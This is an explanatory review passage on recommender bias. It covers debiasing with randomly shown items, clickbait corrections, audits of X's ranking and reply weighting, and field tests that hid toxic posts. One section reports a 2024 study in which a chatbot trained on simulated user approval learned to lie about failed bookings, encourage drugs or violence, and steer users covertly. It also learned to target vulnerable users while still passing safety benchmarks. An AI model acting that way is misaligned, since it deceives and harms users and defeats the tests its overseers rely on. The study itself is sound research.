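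Bonner and Vasile had no data from random showings, though. They simulated it by sampling ratings so that each film appeared about equally often, but people had still chosen to watch those films. Their "random" sample also made up a seventh of the training data, far more than most platforms could devote to random showings. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) adds that matching two sets of parameters makes large, many-layered models difficult to train.

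Liu and colleagues use distillation, in which one model's output helps train another. In one version, a model trained on the random sample predicts the response to each item in the log. The program then adds a fraction of that prediction to the recorded response. A click therefore counts for less if the model predicts that the user would probably not have liked the item.

Their live test used a simpler approach. An advertising system showed random advertisements on 1% of its traffic, and they trained one model on the other 99% and another on all of the traffic. In a 30-day test with more than two million requests a day for each model, the one trained on all of the traffic earned 2.98% more per thousand advertisements shown. In offline tests, it ranked clicked advertisements above unclicked ones 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the other model. A model trained only on the random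 1% ranked advertisements so poorly that the company did not deploy it.

AutoDebias, a method by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), learns how to correct the log by checking itself against the random sample. It gives each log entry a weight and fills in guesses for items the user never rated. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program makes a trial update to the recommender, using the current weights and guesses.
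2. It measures the updated recommender's error on the random sample and adjusts the weights and guesses to reduce it.
3. It repeats the update with the adjusted values and keeps the result.

The table compares the methods by NDCG for the top five items. NDCG is higher when a ranking places the items people liked nearer the top. The random sample held 2,700 ratings for Yahoo! R3 (about 1% of the training data) and 232 for Coat (about 3%).

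| Training method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings only | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Random ratings only | 0.449 | 0.358 |
| Both, simply combined | 0.554 | 0.504 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.549 | 0.509 |
| CausE | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| Distillation (Liu and colleagues) | 0.580 | 0.504 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.522 |

AutoDebias beat ordinary training by 17% on Yahoo! R3 but only 4% on Coat, where a test set of 4,176 ratings makes small differences unreliable. It also worked best with very little random data. With 1% of the random ratings, it still performed well, while distillation did about as well as ordinary training or worse.

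More recent work often uses randomly shown items as test data. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trained models on KuaiRand's ordinary log and tested them on its randomly shown videos. A version that simulated random showings during training did better than another version of the same method. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap between a model's test results on ordinary and random data from Coat. Testing offline on random data would also avoid rewarding a model just for reproducing the old system's choice of items.

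Companies have also reported gains from other corrections to their logs. *USD* (2025) corrects for click bias and for items that appeared on the page without a real chance of a click. In a week-long test on two sections of Taobao's homepage, it raised a click-through measure by 35.4% and 14.5%, and Taobao has since deployed it fully there.

Short tests like this can give misleading results for a new recommender. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a recommender on a small share of traffic still operates in an environment shaped by the old one. For example, creators keep making the videos that the old system favoured. A random sample has the same limitation, because it includes only existing items.

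None of these results shows that users were exploited less. Clicks and advertising income can't show that, and the ratings tests measure only how well a model predicts what people like.

### What random showing leaves in place

Showing items at random works well for the high-commission hotel because the problem comes entirely from which items the site shows and where it places them. It works less well when the problem comes from how people respond to what they see.

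A decoy in the catalogue, for example, still affects choices when nobody has placed it deliberately. Suppose a site fills every slate with three of the four transport options from the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, picked at random, and the traveller looks at all three. Their formula then gives these average chances of a click:

| Option | Shown alone | In random slates |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 52.5% | 26% |
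| Middle | 51.2% | 33% |
| Cheap | 50.0% | 29% |
| Decoy | 40.1% | 17% |

The traveller's favourite drops to third place even though the slates were random. The decoy makes the fast option look expensive whenever the two appear together, and the middle option benefits from being a compromise. On slates without the decoy, the fast option gets more clicks than the cheap one. A model trained on this random log would still rank the favourite below two other options. To recover the initial preferences, the site would have to show each option alone or use a model that accounts for the other options on the slate.

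In KuaiRand, each random video replaced one video in an ordinary recommended list, so a recommender still chose the videos around it. *When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit of the dataset, notes that it doesn't record the random video's position or which video it replaced. Researchers therefore can't fully separate the appeal of a random video from the effect of where it appeared.

Random selection does not stop displayed predictions from swaying people's ratings. It also measures people's current tastes, including any changes the recommender has caused. If months of recommendations have turned a viewer towards conspiracy videos, he will probably click on a randomly selected one too, because he now sincerely prefers them.

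Showing items at random may even benefit clickbait. If a platform had rarely shown a lurid headline that nine in ten people click on, the platform would learn from its random sample how many clicks it had been missing.

### What people do after they click

Feedback collected after a click can help counter clickbait, because by then people have seen the content behind the headline. This feedback can be explicit, such as a like, or implicit, such as how long they stay.

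In *Clicks can be Cheating*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) used data from TikTok and Adressa, a news dataset, to study how often users were satisfied with what they clicked on. They counted a TikTok click as liked if the user gave a thumbs-up, saved the video as a favourite or watched it to the end, and a news click as liked if the visit lasted more than 30 seconds. By these standards, users liked 39% of the TikTok videos they clicked on and 69% of the news articles. For over 60% of the TikTok videos, fewer than half of the clicks ended in a like.

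Likes are scarce on many platforms, so they designed a correction that needs only clicks for training. Their model gives each item a match score m, based on everything known about the item, and an appeal score a, based only on what people see before clicking, such as the caption. Multiplying the two gives the predicted attraction. The correction subtracts the score the item would get if it had the same appeal but only an average match, c, for that user:

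corrected score = m × a − c × a = (m − c) × a

Suppose c is 0.5. A lurid video with a match of 0.6 and an appeal of 0.9 scores 0.54 before the correction, while a plainer video with a match of 0.8 and an appeal of 0.6 scores 0.48. After the correction, the lurid video scores 0.09 and the plainer one 0.18, so the plainer one now ranks higher. If two videos have the same above-average match, the one with the better caption still scores higher.

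Wang and colleagues tested several methods by how highly they ranked clicks that had ended in a like. The table gives NDCG for the top ten items:

| Method | Uses likes | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | No | 0.0333 | 0.0817 |
| Ignoring captions and titles | No | 0.0339 | 0.0780 |
| Propensity weighting | No | 0.0314 | 0.0663 |
| Clickbait correction | No | 0.0370 | 0.0878 |
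| Training only on liked clicks | Yes | 0.0294 | 0.0799 |
| Reordering the top 20 by likes per click | Yes | 0.0367 | 0.0831 |

The clickbait correction improved on ordinary training by 11% for TikTok and 7% for Adressa, but most of that gain came from training the model with a separate appeal score. When Wang and colleagues left out the subtraction, about two-thirds of the improvement in the top 20 items remained for TikTok and 85% for Adressa.

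Training only on liked clicks made the results worse, especially on TikTok, where it discarded about 60% of the data. Reordering the finished list by likes per click worked much better. That method had an unfair advantage, though, because Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the whole dataset, including the likes they used for testing.

Propensity weighting did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. This fits the argument that correcting for how often people saw an item doesn't correct for a misleading headline. But the test didn't suit the method. The weighting prepares a model for items shown at random, and the test used clicks on items shown in the normal way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attractive headlines were more likely to enter their test set, and say that avoiding this would be extremely expensive. KuaiRand now offers one way to avoid it, because it includes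 likes, "hates" and viewing time for randomly shown videos.

Companies are also refining the signals they collect after the click. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) corrects watch time for biases related to users and videos. In a live test on a large platform, its combined model did better than the existing one on watch time, how often people skipped videos and how many days they were active.

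But a recommender can exploit these signals too. Under the standards Wang and colleagues used, the man who watches quarrels until two in the morning counts as liking every video he finishes.

### When the reward itself invites manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether clean data can prevent manipulation by language models when the training objective rewards manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by other language models.

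The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence if they seemed to want approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to steer undecided users towards harmful choices.

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in standard safety data throughout training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might wrongly conclude that the harmful behaviour had stopped.

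They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never notice this steering, although they would probably have discovered the lie eventually.

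The chatbot started with safe behaviour and discovered these tricks because the reward favoured them, so it did not inherit them. Adding clean examples did not change that reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks has a similar incentive, however much random-exposure data its developers add. The comparison is loose because safety data and random showings are different remedies, and the experiment involved no real users.

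In another test, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and treated nearly everyone else appropriately. Its scores on the public tests did not change. A recommender that singled out a similar minority would be hard to catch with a small random sample, because the sample would contain few of their clicks.

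## What X's feed learned from replies, and tests of holding provocative posts back

Outside researchers can record what a social media feed shows people and ask whether they wanted it, or hide some posts and see how people's behaviour changes. Researchers have done both on X (Twitter until July 2023), and have also run tests on Facebook and YouTube. Outsiders can't retrain a platform's models on cleaner data, and none of these studies varied the data the models learned from, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether recommenders inherit manipulation. The results can show what a live recommender promotes, and whether the platform would lose anything by promoting less of it.

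### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The ranking relied on predictions of engagement, and by that April it combined ten of them, including the chances that a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it.

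A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked timeline would have shown. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order, rating each author's emotions and their own, and saying whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

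The newest tweets are a useful comparison because they reflect people's choices of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in both timelines, so only the extra anger in the ranked one is attributed to the ranking. The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each answer varied in the chronological timelines.

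| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

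All these differences are statistically significant, and Milli and colleagues registered their analysis in advance. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer, so a model trained only on engagement would have received no signal of the problem with political tweets.

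People may have given the answers they thought respectable, and judging twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so it also influences the chronological timeline. This probably makes the ranking look better than it is.

In an experiment reported by Nature Asia (2026), X users assigned to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while moving other users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on whom they followed. If a recommender has already influenced whom someone follows, switching it off doesn't undo that influence.

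### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty they had collected for each user, breaking ties at random.

This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

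A feed that follows people's stated preferences could therefore show them mostly posts from people who agree with them. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Perhaps people favour their own race or religion partly out of habit, and would choose otherwise on reflection, but favour their own political side deliberately.

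Milli and colleagues avoided most of the problem by changing how they broke ties. When several tweets had the same number of points, they chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility to the other side without showing people more from their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so a tie-breaking rule can have a large effect. Under this rule, the designer rather than the user decides that hostility is bad.

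Nobody has used this timeline as their real feed, so the exercise can't show whether people would be happier with it or would leave. The pool of tweets was tiny, and about half of it came from Twitter's own ranking. A platform that trained on such answers would no longer count an angry reply as approval, but it would also need answers about posts the old ranking hadn't selected.

Some platforms survey users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from several platforms agreed at a workshop that using these answers can improve retention. But platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, and engagement still dominates ranking.

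### Treating an angry reply as interest

A reply can mean that someone enjoyed a post or that they felt compelled to object to it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether this ambiguity affects what X promotes. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and collected each user's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts from accounts that user followed.

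Participants stated their own values using a standard psychological scheme of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. Epstein and colleagues estimated which values made a post more likely to be promoted, looking only at posts from followed accounts. This avoids a weakness in the Twitter audit, where the ranked timeline could also include posts from accounts the user did not follow.

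They compared these estimates with each person's values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.150. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and held back posts about caring and concern for others. The table gives the results by party.

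| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Users of both parties thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did. In a second preregistered study by Epstein and colleagues, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199).

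Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the responses in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total if every other response counted as much as a like. The feed would then show people more of what they argue with, they would reply again, and the model would learn from those replies too.

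This loop is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. Their data on individual responses cover only 24 hours and 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the data include only about 65 replies.

The figures also don't fit the explanation very well. The posts that Democrats replied to were almost unrelated to their values, with a correlation of −0.070. Even a feed that ranked posts only by the chance of a reply should therefore score about −0.07, but X's actual feed scored −0.229. Random error in such a small sample tends to pull correlations towards zero, so the true mismatch in replies could be larger, but replies may still explain only part of the result.

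The rest could come from posts that are popular with everyone. Epstein and colleagues found that the values in widely liked, shared and discussed posts were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. A feed that favours popular posts would therefore suit Democrats less well, even if it learned nothing from their own angry replies. The study also seems to estimate what the algorithm promotes for users in general, so it is hard to tell whether a particular person's replies changed their own feed.

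### X's reply weighting after July 2026

X did not respond to questions about the study, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, answered in a post on X. He wrote that the model predicting replies had been the biggest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to get a response), and that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more such posts. In July 2026, X therefore gave predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend. Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

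Suppose a user has a 2% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo and a 10% chance of replying to a stranger's insult. The insult's reply score used to be five times the photo's. With the new weight, the photo scores 0.30 and the insult 0.10.

Bier's admission is better evidence for the reply loop than the correlations are, because X can inspect its own model and see what happens when it changes a weight. His claim of success is harder to assess because he gave no figures and did not say how X identifies ragebait. He was also defending a product he had run. Hutchinson (2026) had reported in *Head of Product at X steps down* on 6 August that Bier was leaving but would stay on as an adviser. His claim doesn't contradict the study, whose data were almost two years old when he made it.

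As Bier described it, the change affects how X uses the model's predictions, not how the model makes them, so the model can still predict which insults a user will answer. Over time, though, the log should contain more replies to friends and fewer to provocative strangers, so the change may also affect later models trained on it.

Neither Bier's account nor the study shows whether the model inherited manipulation from its training log or discovered it during training, since a reward for replies could teach a model to favour provocative posts even from a log free of manipulation. To measure inheritance, X would have to train the same model on two logs, one collected under the old weighting and one under a weighting that didn't favour provocation, and then compare the feeds.

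### The rise in time spent on X during 2026

In December 2026, news outlets reported a sharp rise in engagement on X, based on a chart in *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The chart uses estimates from the analytics company SensorTower, which show average time on X rising from about July. By late November it was nearly 40% higher than at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026). In the United States, time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok was broadly steady over the same period, and time on Reddit fell by about 10%. These figures do not show that people engage more the longer they have used X.

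The chart compares months of the year. It doesn't group people by when they joined or follow the same people over time, so it can't show how engagement changes with length of use. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), a Polish report, discusses the chart alongside the two audits, but the chart and the audits share no data. It adds that the number of users was fairly stable until November, when daily users rose by about 8%. Sternstein considered the football World Cup, geopolitical tensions and the American elections as causes, but none explained the whole pattern, and he did not rule out a fault in the data.

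The rise began at about the time that X changed its reply weighting. If Bier is right that the change reduced ragebait, people spent more time on X when there was less of it, which would suggest that the platform had not needed it. But so much else happened that summer that the timing is weak evidence. Experiments that withhold provocative posts from some users but not others give much better evidence.

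### Two field tests of showing people less

In 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic text from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen half of the participants without telling them. A post counted as toxic if a classifier estimated that more than three in ten people would call it toxic.

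The extension hid about 7% of the content the platforms served these users, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day (9%) and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes (7%). Time on Twitter did not fall significantly, but users opened the site less often. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter.

Their time on 38 other sites, such as Reddit, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, almost offsetting the combined fall on Facebook and YouTube. If only one platform removes toxic posts, it may therefore lose users' time to its competitors.

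An experiment inside Facebook, reported in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), had a different result. The researchers were concerned that if a video makes someone slightly keener on similar videos, a recommender that keeps updating on their responses will keep strengthening that preference. They tested a control on videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed but people might find objectionable in large amounts.

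The experiment covered only people whose recommendations had been more than 25% borderline videos over a week. For half of these people, the recommender multiplied each borderline video's score by 0.1, so a video that would otherwise have been shown usually lost its place to something else. Over three weeks, these users saw fewer borderline videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

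| | Toxic posts | Borderline videos |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | Facebook |
| Participants | 742 volunteers | About 74,000 users |
| Who qualified | Mostly desktop users | Users who had seen many such videos |
| Control | Extension hid posts | Recommender lowered scores |
| Length | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Main result | Less time, fewer advertisements seen | Up to 2% more interactions |

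### Why engagement fell in one test and rose in the other

The tests measured different things. Replacing a borderline video can raise interactions while lowering viewing time. For example, a man might watch a borderline video on Facebook for 30 seconds but press nothing, because he doesn't want his name next to it. If Facebook shows him a cookery video instead, he might watch for only 20 seconds but like it. Kalimeris and colleagues don't report viewing time or advertising, so both may have fallen. They also give no margin of error for the 2%, and "up to" suggests that the usual gain was smaller.

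Another experiment, cited by Milli and colleagues, supports this explanation. Piccardi and colleagues moved politically hostile posts further down people's Twitter feeds and found no fall in likes or shares. Hostile posts are much closer to toxic text than to borderline videos, so the type of content can't be the whole reason for the difference.

The choice of users probably matters as well. When a quarter of the videos someone sees are of one kind, another adds little, and a change may be welcome. Most people in the toxicity test had seen far less of what the extension removed. Facebook might have found a loss if it had held back borderline videos from people who saw only a few, and the toxicity test might have shown a gain among people whose feeds were full of abuse.

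Facebook's recommender could also fill the gap with the next-best video for that person, whereas the extension only removed posts and moved up whatever came below. Some of the fall in time spent might therefore come from disrupting the feed's ranking. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt this, citing a Facebook experiment in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't reduce the time they spent on the platform.

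They also ran a survey experiment, without a feed, with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%. Toxic posts seem to make people curious about the argument in the comments. Borderline videos give people less to argue about, so a platform that removes one probably loses only the time people would have spent watching it.

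The same researchers had already developed a theory of this difference in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024). In their model, a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if the content makes them spend more time there. A platform funded by subscriptions has less reason to show such content, because the harm reduces what people will pay. The theory fits both field tests if toxic posts make people spend more time on the site and an excess of borderline videos doesn't.

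People can engage more with toxic posts without being glad to see them. In the survey experiment, people seemed to want more money to read similar posts again after seeing a hateful one, but not after seeing one that was merely profane. Showing people hateful posts comes closer to exploiting them, since they clicked on something they would apparently rather have avoided.

A company that judged these controls by their effect on engagement in short tests would probably keep the limit on borderline videos and reject the filter for toxic posts, so it could end up favouring provocation without intending to.

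### Whether the recommenders noticed

Both field tests changed the feedback users could give, although neither was designed to study what the recommenders would learn from it. People can't click on a post that an extension has hidden, so for six weeks the treated users in the toxicity test gave the platforms almost no positive feedback on toxic posts from their desktop browsers. If the recommenders had been learning quickly from each person's clicks on toxic posts, they should have started offering those users fewer toxic posts.

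Before the extension removed anything, the posts the platforms offered were about equally toxic for both groups, with an average toxicity of 0.064 for treated users and 0.063 for the others. This is some evidence against a fast loop in which each person's own reactions to toxic posts determine how many more they get.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about inheritance in general. Participants did roughly 40% of their Twitter and Facebook browsing on other devices, where they could still react to toxic posts. The average also includes comments, which depend heavily on who else is in the discussion. Most importantly, the platforms train their models on the behaviour of millions of people, and a few hundred volunteers can't noticeably change the training data. If the models had already learned that toxic posts attract attention, the experiment would not have changed that.

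In the Facebook test, the two groups saw about the same number of borderline videos at first, and the gap grew over the three weeks. The recommender may have been learning from the changed feedback, since people who see fewer borderline videos also click on fewer. But the limit may also have taken effect at different times for different users, and Kalimeris and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

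### What people learn to post

A feed also affects the people who write for it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what will spread from the messages that ranking rewards. As they adapt, the available posts change for everyone, including people who never use the ranked feed.

Clementson uses this to make sense of conflicting experiments. During the 2020 American election, researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months and found no measurable effect on several political attitudes. But such an experiment changes the feeds of only some readers, while people keep writing posts for the ranking that everyone else sees. Any effect of ranking on what people write therefore reaches both the changed and unchanged feeds, so comparing the two groups of readers can't detect it.

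Suppose 10% of the posts from the accounts people follow are hostile, and ranking doubles that share to 20%. Authors notice that hostile posts get more attention and write more of them, so after a year 15% of their posts are hostile. If ranking still doubles the share, 30% of the posts in the ranked feed are now hostile. An audit that compares the ranked feed with the chronological one will find a doubling both times, but it will not detect that the hostile share of the chronological feed has risen from 10% to 15%.

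The later training data also change, however the platform collects them. Even a random sample of posts would have gone from 10% hostile to 15%. The simulations by Zhu and colleagues can't represent this form of feedback because their items are fixed in advance.

Clementson's article is a commentary and does not test the argument, but the toxicity experiment supports part of it. The extension never hid participants' own writing, yet the posts and comments of those with filtered feeds became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. What people see evidently affects what they write, which other people then see and respond to.

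But the extension didn't change the reach of the participants' posts, so they were not responding to a change in what the platforms rewarded. They may have been copying the tone around them, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. Clementson's claim is about authors who learn from the attention they get. Testing it would require a platform to change the ranking for a whole community of authors and readers, then track what people post.
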